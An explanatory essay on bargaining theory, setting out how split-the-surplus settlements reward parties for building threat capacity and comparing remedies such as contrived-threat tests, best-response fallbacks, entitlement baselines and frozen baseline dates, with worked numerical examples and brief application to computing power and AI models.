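# Designing settlements that remove the reward for building threat capacity

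## How a settlement comes to reward the capacity to do harm

The bargaining problem is how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement when either could walk away. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, put it into the mathematical form that game theorists still use. His examples were a single seller facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and wage talks between an employer and a union. In each case, many agreements would leave both parties better off than no agreement, but the parties disagree about which to choose.

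A formal description begins with the set of possible agreements, each a pair of payoffs. The no-deal payoffs are what each party would get if talks failed now. The baseline, or disagreement point, is the pair of payoffs from which the parties measure their gains. A division rule takes a baseline and a set of possible agreements and selects one agreement from the set. Most authors set the baseline equal to the no-deal payoffs and use a single term for both, but the two can differ. For example, two heirs could agree to measure their gains from what each owned when their parent died, regardless of what either has done since. Their baseline would then differ from what they would get in court today.

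Nash's 1950 paper leaves out harm by covering only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The payoffs without a deal are therefore fixed, and Nash set them at zero. He required that the parties leave no joint gain unused, that parties in identical positions gain equally, that removing options they would not have chosen anyway make no difference, and that the outcome not depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If the parties can pay each other in money, and money is a fair measure of what they care about, the product is largest when both make the same profit.

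Threat capacity is the ability to make another party worse off if there is no agreement. When parties can acquire it, they can partly determine the no-deal payoffs, so a settlement rule that measures gains relative to those payoffs rewards them for acquiring it.

### The split-the-surplus rule

Suppose that an agreement produces a sum S, which parties A and B can share in any proportion, and that without a deal they would have dA and dB. The agreement adds S − dA − dB to what they would have had anyway. This addition is the surplus. Under the split-the-surplus rule each party gets its baseline payoff plus half of the surplus, so that with the no-deal payoffs as baseline

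A's share = dA + (S − dA − dB)/2 = S/2 + (dA − dB)/2

and B's share is the rest, S/2 − (dA − dB)/2.

In the last form of the expression, the no-deal payoffs appear only as a difference, a point that *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) attributes to Nash. Party A therefore gains half of every unit it adds to its own no-deal payoff and half of every unit it takes away from B's. For example, a firm can improve its settlement with a customer by finding a second customer, which raises its own no-deal payoff, or by finding a way to burn down the first customer's warehouse, which lowers that customer's.

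*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a pseudonymous essay (Diffractor, 2022), describes a party that gains access to an action it does not care about but that the other party would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. Equal division of the surplus entitles the first party to demand 500 dollars. Everyone then has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting others to gain leverage in negotiations, with no intention of using them.

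This pattern also occurs without weapons. An earlier working paper, also titled *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), lists people whose positions are valuable because they can cause trouble for others: a small member of a lending syndicate who obstructs a restructuring, a minor shareholder who sues the directors, and a municipal employee who can make building permits expensive to obtain. Some of these people contribute almost nothing to the joint gain. The others pay them because reaching an agreement is worth more than being obstructed.

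### A running example

Suppose an agreement between A and B is worth 100, and each party's no-deal payoff is 20. Before the talks, each can "arm" by spending 10 on threat capacity. Arming raises a party's own no-deal payoff by 10 and cuts the other's by 20. Only the party that arms bears the expense, and it can't recover the money whether or not the talks succeed. The no-deal payoffs below are given before subtracting this expense.

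| Who arms | No-deal payoffs (A / B) | Shares of the 100 (A / B) | Net of arming costs (A / B) | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 |
| A only | 30 / 0 | 65 / 35 | 55 / 35 | 90 |
| B only | 0 / 30 | 35 / 65 | 35 / 55 | 90 |
| Both | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 | 80 |

In the second row, Party A has raised its own no-deal payoff to 30 and cut B's to zero, so the surplus is 70. A gets 30 plus half the surplus, which is 65, and keeps 55 after paying for its arms. A has gained 5 and B has lost 15, and their combined loss of 10 is the amount A spent on arms.

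A does better by arming whatever B does. If B stays unarmed, A gets 55 by arming and 50 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 40 by arming and 35 by not arming. The advantage is 5 in both cases because the rule depends only on the difference between the no-deal payoffs, and A's arms shift that difference by 30 regardless of B's decision. B faces the same choice, so both arm. They still split the total equally, as they would have without arms, but the total has fallen from 100 to 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been.

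Most of A's gain from arming comes from the harm to B. Arming adds 15 units to A's share, 5 from improving its own no-deal payoff and 10 from damaging B's. If the same outlay had only improved A's own position, A would have spent 10 to gain 5, and so would not have made it. Arming is profitable only if the two sides settle, because it leaves A no better off if talks fail. If B is unarmed, an armed A has 30 minus the 10 it spent, which is the 20 it would have had anyway. If B is armed, A is left with nothing whether or not it has armed.

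The surplus from agreement rises from 60 when neither party arms to 80 when both do, because a breakdown would then do them more harm. A mediator who judged the talks by this surplus would therefore think the most valuable settlement was the one in the row where both parties end up with least.

### Nash's variable-threat model

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the bargaining theory Nash had published three years earlier to situations in which threats can play a role. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994), from a Nobel seminar, describes the model as a game in two stages. In the first stage, each party commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these two threats together determine the no-deal payoffs. In the second, the parties use Nash's bargaining solution to divide the gains over those payoffs. If they cannot agree, they must carry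 out their threats.

Each party can anticipate how the division will depend on the threats and choose its own threat to increase its share. When payments in money are possible, A's share rises with dA − dB and B's share falls with it, so the first stage is a zero-sum game in which A tries to raise this difference and B tries to lower it. The game has a value δ, which means that A can guarantee a difference of at least δ whatever B threatens, and B can keep it from exceeding δ whatever A threatens. The settlement gives A S/2 + δ/2 and B S/2 − δ/2.

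In a small game from Kohlberg and Neyman, binding threats help a player who would otherwise do badly. Player 1 can cooperate or wreck the venture, and wrecking it leaves both with nothing. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 chooses between a division that gives 1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, and one that gives them 2 and 4. Without bargaining, player 1 cooperates, since 1 is better than nothing, and player 2 takes the 5. With binding threats, player 1 threatens to wreck the venture, so the difference in no-deal payoffs becomes zero and the players split the 6 equally, 3 each. Player 2 therefore gives up 2 units to avert an action that player 1 would never have taken for its own sake.

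In this model, a threat is worth less if carrying it out would also harm the party making it. A threat that would harm its maker by one unit and the other party by two still raises the maker's share by half a unit, while one that would harm both equally gains nothing. When Kohlberg and Neyman alter their game so that wrecking the venture can leave player 1 at −1, player 1's share falls from 3 to 2.5. Their 2017 paper applies the idea to an official who must approve the work of many people. The power to refuse is worth about a quarter of their total output. If refusing without good reason carries an expected penalty of a fraction c of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected penalty of half the lost output would therefore cut the official's share from about 25 per cent of output to a little over 6 per cent.

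In one game from the same paper, the solution gives player 1 two of the three units, even though the possible payoffs are symmetrical and each player can guarantee itself zero. Player 1 gets more because it alone determines which player comes out ahead if the talks fail. Kohlberg and Neyman also deduce that taking an option away from a player never raises that player's payoff. Conversely, a new way of doing harm never lowers its owner's payoff, as long as it costs nothing to acquire.

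All this depends on the threats being binding. Nash noted that a threat has little force unless its maker must carry it out, because in general "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". His model therefore needs something like an umpire who holds the parties to their word. Without one, a sceptical opponent would expect player 1 to cooperate after all and would refuse to pay. The no-deal point can be quite different depending on whether threats are binding. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) plots both versions for one game. If threats are not binding, the no-deal point is the outcome in which each party does what is best for itself given the other's action. If they are, it is the threat point, where one party would be at −3 and the other at 2.

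Reputation can partly replace the umpire by making threats credible. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two parties who affect each other's payoffs in every period until they sign a contract. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational party can then secure almost exactly its share under Nash's threat model by posing as a stubborn type who demands that share, accepts nothing less, and carries out the Nash threat while waiting. Without the stubborn types, almost any efficient division could result. The parties still need binding contracts, so the result applies to cases where a signed deal is trustworthy and the only doubt is about the threats.

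In the running example, the no-deal payoffs are what would actually happen without a deal, so an armed party does not have to persuade anyone that the damage would follow.

### When arming uses up resources

In Nash's model, a threat causes no loss unless someone carries it out, and rational parties agree before that happens. Threats therefore change how the total is divided but not its size, so a critic could call the result unfair but not wasteful. In later models, the parties also use up resources to acquire the capacity to threaten, and everyone bears that loss.

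*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties that claim the same land. Each divides its labour between working its land and making guns. More guns raise a party's chance of winning the disputed land in a fight, and so its no-deal payoff, but making them leaves less to consume. After arming, the parties normally divide the land by a known rule, since both prefer a sure share to a gamble on all or nothing. The guns can also represent legal fees or lobbying. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) likewise treats arming and litigation spending as choices that change both the parties' no-deal payoffs and the range of agreements they can reach.

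Anbarci and colleagues find that, under the split-the-surplus rule, both parties bear the cost of one party's guns through the smaller surplus, but only the owner benefits. The reward for arming is smaller in the running example because the party that arms pays the whole 10 itself. If the 10 came out of the shared sum instead, a lone armed party would end with 60 and its opponent with 30, and the profit from arming first would double from 5 to 10.

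*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) shows how large the waste can become without a settlement. In its model, two players divide their endowments between arms and production, and each takes a share of the total output equal to its share of the arms. If each has an endowment of 50 and neither arms, they produce 100 and have 50 each. This cannot last, because a player who put a single unit into arms against an unarmed neighbour would take all of the remaining 99. In equilibrium each puts 25 into arms, output falls to 50, and each ends with 25. The loss is greater than in the running example, where the parties can buy only one fixed amount of threat capacity and a settlement rule passes on only half of that capacity's effect.

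Anbarci and colleagues assume that the parties cannot write an enforceable agreement not to arm, which would be an obvious remedy. The assumption is reasonable in many disputes, because the preparation happens before the talks begin, often out of sight, and much of it has other uses. The parties may still be able to agree in advance on how they will divide the gains when the talks come.

### The design target

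A settlement removes the reward for building threat capacity if no party can raise its net payoff by spending more on that capacity, whatever the other party spends. The split-the-surplus rule fails this test in the running example, where spending 10 units on threat capacity raises the spender's share by 15 units.

A settlement can meet the target even if threats still have some effect on it. Arming moves the difference between the no-deal payoffs by 30, and the split-the-surplus rule passes on half of that, so the arming party gains 15 for an outlay of 10. If the rule passed on a third, the party would gain 10 and make no profit. The cheaper the capacity is to build, the smaller the share a rule can pass on without rewarding it. If the same capacity cost 3 instead of 10, the limit would be a tenth.

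Three families of design aim to remove all or part of the reward for building threat capacity. The first uses a frozen baseline, fixed at the state of affairs on an earlier date. The second uses division rules with low threat-sensitivity, meaning that a party's share rises little when it adds a unit of threat capacity. The third uses safe Pareto improvements, a method from research on cooperation between AI systems, which change how the parties bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Each design needs the consent of the stronger party, which may be doing well under the existing rule and can usually refuse anything worse than its no-deal payoff. Each must also keep the parties from simply moving their spending into a contest over which baseline to use.

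## Deciding which capacities should not count

A designer who wants to stop rewarding threat capacity must first decide what counts as threat capacity. A party can improve its bargaining position by gaining the power to harm the other, by becoming better at managing alone, or by defending itself. The split-the-surplus rule rewards all three, because any change in the difference between the parties' no-deal payoffs changes the split.

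In the running example, 10 of the 15 that arming adds to A's share come from the harm to B. Suppose the rule ignored that harm and counted only A's own improvement. If A alone armed, the baseline would be 30 for A and 20 for B, leaving a surplus of 50. A would get 55 and keep 45 after paying for its arms, less than the 50 it would have had unarmed. If B had armed, A would end with 40 by arming too and 45 by staying unarmed. Neither party would arm, because each would do better unarmed whatever the other did.

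Defence is harder to classify because it has no effect until the other side can attack. Suppose A can spend 4 on a wall that blocks half the damage from B's arms. If only B is armed, the wall raises A's no-deal payoff from 0 to 10 and its share from 35 to 40, so A gains 1 after paying for it. Once A has a wall, arming adds only 10 to B's share, which is what the arms cost, so B has no reason to arm. A designer would therefore not usually want to discourage walls. However, some defences make attack more attractive, because a party that can shield itself from retaliation loses less by carrying out a threat.

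To tell threats from other ways of gaining an advantage, a designer has to know why a party would harm the other, or what the other party had a right to expect. Looking at whose payoff has changed isn't enough, because a party can raise its own payoff by harming the other. If A's arms raise its no-deal payoff by 10 because A could seize 10 from B, A's gain comes from harming B.

### Acts chosen only for their influence

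Thomas Schelling separated two kinds of statement that people commonly call threats. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is only describing its incentives. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour is threatening something it would rather not do, even after the employer refuses. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that the union may still want to bind itself to strike, because if the threat works, the union gains and never has to carry it out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, also held that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so the threatener's main problem is being believed.

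In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) turned this difference into a test for which agreements courts should enforce. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had the threat been impossible to make. If the act would have happened anyway, the statement is a warning. A supplier might demand a higher price halfway through a contract, for example. If its costs have risen so far that it would otherwise abandon the job, courts should enforce the new price, because forbidding the demand would leave the customer with no delivery, which both sides like less than the higher price. If the supplier would otherwise have delivered, courts should refuse to enforce the new price, because forbidding the demand leaves the customer with the original contract.

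This test distinguishes a bonus from a penalty when the payoffs are the same. "You will get 60 if you sign and 40 if you do not" could describe a bonus of 20 for signing or a penalty of 20 for refusing. Which it is depends on what the other party would have received if nobody could attach a condition.

Elhauge applies the test to a 2012 ruling of the US Supreme Court on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had passed a law expanding the programme, and states that refused the expansion could lose their existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. The court struck down the threat to the existing money but let the government withhold the new money. Congress could lawfully have withheld either, but it preferred the old programme to none, so it would have kept funding it if it could not have used the money as leverage. It offered the new money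 only to get the expansion. If Congress had preferred abolishing Medicaid to leaving it unchanged, the same statement would have been a warning, which Elhauge considers permissible.

It is hard to find out what would have happened without the threat. The Medicaid case provides some evidence, since Congress did not try to abolish the programme after the court ruled out the threat. Usually there is no such evidence, and the parties have reason to mislead. The online essay *extortion and trade negotiations* points out that a negotiator can present a harmful act as beyond their control, for instance by blaming a reckless president back home. It also discusses a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple. This is clearly blackmail if the photographer was looking for such couples, but less clearly so if the couple walked into a picture of something else.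 If only the photographers who happened to work near popular meeting places stayed in business, the trade as a whole would depend on these payments even if none of the photographers intended to extort anyone.

### Fallbacks that are best responses

A designer can avoid questions about motive by looking at what each party would do if talks failed. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes a best-response criterion, under which the baseline includes only fallback actions that each party would really choose at that point, given the other's action. A pair of such actions is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by changing its own action alone. The parties then split the surplus over that baseline equally.

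The criterion reduces player 1's share from 3 units to 1 in Kohlberg and Neyman's joint venture game. A binding threat to wreck the venture brought player 1 half of the 6 units. But player 1 would actually cooperate if talks failed, so the baseline becomes 1 unit for player 1 and 5 for player 2, which leaves no surplus to divide.

A designer who adopts the criterion has to give up the principle that having more options never lowers a player's payoff. The essay defends this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver acquires a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns. A critic in the essay's comments replied that drivers with a steering wheel could still adopt a policy of going straight, and should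 if it raises their payoff. On this view, going straight is a genuine fallback, even though it is a poor response to an opponent who is also going straight.

Chicken also has more than one equilibrium. Either driver could be the one who swerves, and each wants the baseline to be the equilibrium in which the other does. The essay recommends correlated equilibria, in which the parties can follow a shared random signal, much as drivers follow a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying it. These are easier to compute than ordinary Nash equilibria, but there are usually many of them, and the essay offers no principled way to choose. Also, if the parties always reach agreement, nobody observes what they would have done otherwise.

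The best-response criterion has a more serious weakness as a way to discourage arming. It applies to what a party would do with the capacities it already has, and a party can invest to change its own best response. Elhauge describes a supplier who takes on debt so that it could not pay full damages for breaking a contract. Breaking the contract then becomes profitable, which makes the threat to break it believable. The supplier's fallback would count under the best-response criterion but not under Elhauge's test, because the supplier would never have taken on the debt if it could not have used the threat.

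The armed parties in the running example are in a similar position to this supplier. Their no-deal payoffs are what they would really get if talks failed, so the best-response criterion does not reduce the reward for arming. The designer needs to examine the earlier decision to arm. Arms that cost 10 leave A no better off if talks fail, so A has no reason to buy them except to influence a settlement. If they cost only 6 and B was unarmed, A would have 24 with them and 20 without, and would buy them even with no settlement to influence. Under Elhauge's test, the harm to B would then count in full as a by-product of that purchase, even though B would lose as much as when the arms cost 10.

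### What the victim was entitled to expect

Philosophers face the same problem when they try to define coercive proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that any threat has the form "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that", but so does any ordinary commercial offer. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline. An armed robber proposes harm to someone who would otherwise have walked home safely, whereas a travel agent who refuses to hand over a free holiday leaves the customer no worse off than before.

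Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. In Nozick's example, which Kiener's *Coercion* treats as the standard one, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

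The example matters to a designer because a baseline drawn from past behaviour would reward a party for making harm routine before the talks began. Such a baseline can also make an ordinary offer look like a threat. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were last week, but *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that this is only a poorer offer.

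Alan Wertheimer relied more directly on entitlement. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often because the proposer would be violating their rights. It is coercive if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This standard handles cases that are difficult for the other criteria. Suppose a thief could take gold worth 10 from a house, and the owner could save it with a fight that costs 4. Fighting is the owner's best response, so the promise to fight is only a statement of incentives. But if the thief takes the gold one piece at a time, and each piece is worth less than the fight costs, fighting is no longer the best response to any single theft. A designer who ignored the owner's promise to fight would let the thief take all the gold. The promise counts under an entitlement standard because the thief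 has no right to the gold, so being kept from it does not leave them worse off than they ought to be.

A drawback of this standard is that the parties must agree on their rights, which may be what they are disputing. Elhauge also objects that some people will do wrong whatever the rules of bargaining are. A slave owner who is forbidden to offer to skip a beating in return for work will beat the slave anyway. Elhauge would leave such wrongs to direct penalties. This is sensible for the narrower purpose of removing the incentive to build threat capacity, because a party that would do the harm anyway did not build the capacity for it to win a better settlement. A designer who also wants the settlement to be fair will need some account of rights. The philosopher David Gauthier's baseline, which excludes what a party gained by making the other worse off, is one attempt at such an account.

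Entitlement also helps with harm done without an explicit threat. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it has blocked the recipient's alternatives, as when an employer offers a castaway a pittance while stopping anyone from building boats. In the running example, B's no-deal payoff is zero once A has armed, so a share of 35 looks generous, even though B would have had 50 if A had not armed.

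### The cost of ignoring too much

A designer who, to be safe, ignored everything a party might do to make disagreement worse for the other would also penalize people who only decline to give something away. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that Alice wants, and he can sell it to her or throw it in the bin. Bob gains nothing by binning it, so his refusal to hand it over unless Alice pays resembles a threat to destroy something she values. Under the ROSE value, a division rule meant to disregard the power to destroy, Alice would owe him about one cent, so if the ingredients cost a dollar, Bob would not bake again.

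Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party pays for an investment before the bargaining, cannot recover the money, and then has to share the return with someone who paid nothing. Bob could avoid this by ringing Alice before baking, when she would agree to pay $1.01 for a loaf she was sure to want. If there were only an even chance of her wanting it, she would have to pay $2.02 when she did, to cover the wasted loaves. A rule based only on the cost of the loaf being sold would still pay Bob too little.

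We can distinguish the baker from the armed party by comparing each party's no-deal payoff with what it would have been without the investment. If Bob bakes a loaf and throws it away, Alice is as well off as if he had never baked, but if A arms and talks fail, B's payoff is 20 lower than if A had never armed.

Even under the split-the-surplus rule, there is a hold-up problem when an investment is useful only inside the agreement, because the investor gets only half of the return. A rule that ignored productive alternatives would extend the problem to investments that are useful everywhere. Suppose that, instead of arming, A can spend 10 on a machine that produces 15 with or without B. The machine raises the value of the agreement to 115 and A's no-deal payoff to 35.

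| How the baseline treats the machine | Shares (A / B) | A's net payoff | Does A buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it | 65 / 50 | 55 | Yes |
| Ignores it | 57.5 / 57.5 | 47.5 | No, since A has 50 without it |

A receives the whole return of 15 if the baseline includes the machine, but only 7.5 if it doesn't. Since 7.5 is less than the machine cost, A would not buy it, and the parties together would lose the 5 it would have added. Mistakenly counting one party's power to harm wastes the 10 that the party spends on arms. Which mistake is worse depends on how much useful investment the parties could make and how cheaply they could arm.

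Some improvements in a party's alternatives are not useful in this sense. If A and B are certain to agree, a second customer whom A never serves adds nothing to the total, and paying A for finding one can encourage a wasteful search. The customer would be valuable, though, if the talks might fail.

### Computing power and AI models

These distinctions are especially hard to apply to artificial intelligence, where one investment can raise output, strengthen defences and create the power to harm. A company can use the same computers to run its business and to attack a rival. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's systems. A designer who counted data centres or measured general ability could not tell which use the owner intended, and the owner could change its plans after the settlement rule took effect.

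Suppose the machine in the previous example is a computing cluster, which A could also use to cut B's no-deal payoff from 20 to 0. If the baseline includes everything the cluster can do, A gets 75 of the 115 and keeps 65 after paying for the cluster. If the baseline includes only the cluster's output, A gets 65 and keeps 55, still more than the 50 it would have without the cluster. Leaving out the harm therefore reduces A's reward by 10 without discouraging a useful purchase. If the designer could not separate the output from the harm and ignored the cluster altogether, A would again keep only 47.5 and would not buy it.

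The criteria exclude different things. If A would gain nothing by attacking B's systems after talks failed, the attack is not a best response and A would do it only for leverage, so both tests exclude it. If A could profit by stealing B's models, the theft might well be its best response, and only an entitlement standard would clearly keep it out of the baseline. Ordinary use of a capacity can also lower B's no-deal payoff, as when A buys up chips that B needs or wins B's customers with a better product. A settlement that ignored all such losses would shelter B from competition.

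One practical approach is to compare what a party bought with the cheapest system that would have given it the same output and protection. If A paid 10 for a cluster but could have bought an equally productive one with no use against B for 8, the extra 2 went on threat capacity. The comparison requires good estimates of the harmless version's cost and performance. A is likely to know most about both, and it benefits from making the harmless version look expensive or inadequate.

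## Fixing the baseline at an earlier date

To tell harmful capacities from useful ones, a designer needs information that the parties have reason to hide. The designer can avoid much of this work by using a frozen baseline, which means measuring the parties' gains from how things stood on a date before they began to prepare for the talks. The parties can still arm, but whatever they build after that date has no effect on how they divide the gains.

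The parties, or a mediator acting for them, first choose a baseline date. They record what each party owned, produced and controlled on that date, and estimate from this what each would have had if talks had failed then. When the actual talks take place, they apply the division rule to those estimates and disregard any change in the no-deal payoffs since the baseline date.

Under the split-the-surplus rule, the recorded payoffs replace the current ones, but the parties still divide what the agreement is worth when they make it. A can still raise its share by making the agreement more valuable, but not by changing what would happen without one. In the running example, the recorded payoffs are 20 and 20, so the parties split the 100 equally regardless of who has armed.

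| Who arms after the date | Actual no-deal payoffs (A / B) | Shares under the frozen baseline (A / B) | Net of arming costs (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| A only | 30 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 50 |
| B only | 0 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 40 |
| Both | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 |

A now ends with 40 if it arms and 50 if it does not, whatever B does. Arming used to gain A 5 and now loses it 10, the full cost of the arms. B also has less to fear from A arming, since its share stays at 50 either way.

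An enforceable agreement not to arm would give the same result, but enforcing it would require finding any hidden arms. Completely freezing the baseline avoids that search, because arms built after the baseline date do not improve a party's settlement, even if they are hidden.

The freeze discourages a party from arming only to the extent that it expects a settlement. Suppose arms cost 6 and still add 10 to their owner's no-deal payoff. A party that is certain of a settlement loses 6 by arming, and a party that is certain the talks will fail gains 4. Arming is worthwhile once the chance of failure is above 60 per cent. A frozen baseline is therefore a weak deterrent between parties who doubt they will ever agree.

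### What a freeze depends on

The date has to come before either party foresaw the talks. If A had foreseen them and armed first, the recorded payoffs would be 30 and 0, and A would collect 65 in every later settlement that used them. The safest date is one that has already passed when the parties first hear of it, since announcing a future date encourages them to race to build threat capacity before it arrives. But a very early date also has drawbacks, because older records are worse and more will have changed since then for reasons unrelated to threats.

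Both parties must also be able to check the record. Under the split-the-surplus rule, an error of 10 in A's recorded payoff changes A's share by 5. Land registers, audited accounts and published laws are useful because the parties made them for other purposes. But even good documents show only what a party had, so someone must still estimate what it would have been left with after a breakdown. That estimate is easiest when the parties were living peacefully without a deal on the chosen date, because their no-deal payoffs were then what they were already getting.

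A complete freeze also ignores useful changes along with harmful ones. For example, A would not buy the machine from the previous section, because the frozen baseline leaves it out. The designer can fix this by updating A's baseline for the machine but not for arms, but must then sort useful changes from harmful ones again. The fixed date still leaves less to sort, because only later changes matter. It also lets the designer assign the burden of proof. A later improvement could count only if its owner shows that it adds to output without harming the other party.

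No-deal payoffs can also change through events that neither party caused. If a flood reduced B's no-deal payoff from 20 to 5, the ordinary rule would cut B's share from 50 to 42.5, while a complete freeze would leave it at 50. The freeze then works as insurance. Many parties would want such insurance in advance, but the one that escaped the flood may not want it afterwards.

Finally, the parties must not reopen the division once one of them has grown stronger. The economist James Buchanan worked through an example in which they do in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter on the online library Econlib. Without an agreement, A would end up with 10 units and B with 2, after subtracting what each spends on attack and defence. They agree to disarm and each gains 5, leaving A with 15 and B with 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a real struggle would now leave them with 6 each.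 A may then accept 13 and let B have 9, because B seems too likely to violate the old division.

The split-the-surplus rule would give 15 and 7 on the old no-deal payoffs and 11 each on the new ones. Buchanan's revised settlement is exactly halfway between these two divisions. In the running example, if A alone had armed, moving halfway would raise its share from 50 to 57.5. A would have spent 10 to gain 7.5, so arming would still leave it worse off. Arming would be worthwhile if the settlement moved more than two-thirds of the way towards the division on current payoffs, or if there were more than a two-thirds chance that the parties abandoned the freeze altogether. If the arms cost 3 instead of 10, both thresholds would fall to one-fifth. A freeze can therefore survive less renegotiation when threat capacity is cheaper.

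B's bargaining position in Buchanan's example is also weaker than it looks, because starting a struggle would reduce B's holdings from 7 under the old settlement to 6. A may still make concessions, because A would fall from 15 to 6. In a large community, Buchanan expects the pressure to come through whoever enforces the agreement. The state may become less willing to punish violations as the rights it protects diverge from what people could win by force, and a freeze then fails without anyone formally reopening the settlement.

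### Which state of affairs to record

The simplest baseline is the status quo on the chosen date, meaning what each party actually had. It is the easiest to document, and the parties do not have to agree on how they came to have it. Buchanan defends starting from the status quo because it is the only arrangement that exists. "We start from here", he writes, adding that this does not endorse how things are. But his argument supports today's status quo, and a freeze uses an earlier one. The reason to use an earlier one is that nobody could have built threat capacity to influence a settlement that nobody yet expected.

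The status quo on any date includes the results of earlier force. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls as saying that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Fixing the baseline at an earlier date eliminates only the advantages that build up after that date. This limit matters a great deal to a party that lost territory the year before that date, but less to a designer who wants only to stop further arming, since a party can't change what it did in the past.

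#### The expected outcome of conflict

Buchanan's own starting point is more basic than the status quo. *Constitutional Contract*, an earlier chapter of the same work on Econlib, describes two people living on an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and taking the other's. Eventually neither can do better by changing only how they divide their own effort, and Buchanan calls what each then has the natural distribution. He holds that this is the only position that stands out before a contract, and that the two have no basis for negotiating until they reach it.

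Buchanan argues that someone who lives well by stealing would not agree to start from what each person produces. Suppose A produces 20 and B produces 4 if they leave each other alone, and a struggle would leave A with 12 and B with 6. B will not accept a rule that each keeps what they produce, because B would get 2 less than from the struggle. A can get B's agreement by first handing over something between 2 and 8, which leaves both better off than the struggle would. Buchanan concludes that property rights may have to begin with such a transfer.

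This baseline has the advantage of requiring only self-interest from the parties, since both prefer the settlement to fighting. But it rewards people for being good at taking things. Buchanan extends the reasoning to slavery. If one side is much stronger, the contract may require the weak to work for the strong while letting the weak keep slightly more than they could have held on to in a struggle.

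Whether the baseline also rewards arming depends on how the designer predicts the struggle would go. If the prediction uses the arms each party holds now, the baseline is the same as the current no-deal payoffs, and A still gains 15 by arming. Using each party's strength on an earlier date removes that reward, though it still favours the party that was better at fighting then.

A conflict baseline can favour one side even when neither has built any threat capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes Richard Braithwaite as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In a 1954 lecture, he discussed two musicians, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. Each would like to play in the evenings without the other playing. On a scale where each man's best outcome is 1 and his worst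 is 0, their payoffs are as follows.

| What happens that evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that without an agreement both would play at once. That is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who likes silence even less, so Matthew can hold out for more. Braithwaite's rule gave him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three well-known division rules on this game, and all three give Matthew the larger share. Nash's rule gives Luke the least, one evening in 14 according to the Encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

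We can see how much of this comes from the baseline by changing only the baseline. If Luke plays a fraction x of the evenings and Matthew plays the rest, Luke's payoff is 1/2 + x/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7x/9. Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains over the baseline. If the baseline is both men playing, that product is (1/2 + x/2)(8/9 − 7x/9), which is largest at x = 1/14. If the baseline is silence, it is (1/3 + x/2)(1 − 7x/9), which is largest at x = 13/42. Changing the baseline to silence therefore raises Luke's share from about 7 per cent of the evenings to about 31 per cent. He still gets less than half because he enjoys Matthew's evenings more than Matthew enjoys his.

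In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), Rawls made the example more extreme. Matthew is now a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls wrote, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness". He accepted that game theory might describe how rational egoists behave, but argued that an account of fairness can't take everyone's preferences and relative positions as given.

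A freeze would not answer Rawls's objection, because Matthew's advantage comes from his tastes, which would be the same on any date. If Matthew bought earplugs so that he could bear the noise for longer, a freeze would exclude the earplugs but leave his original advantage in place. That advantage is a problem only for a designer who wants to answer Rawls's objection as well as prevent waste, since Matthew spent nothing to acquire his tastes.

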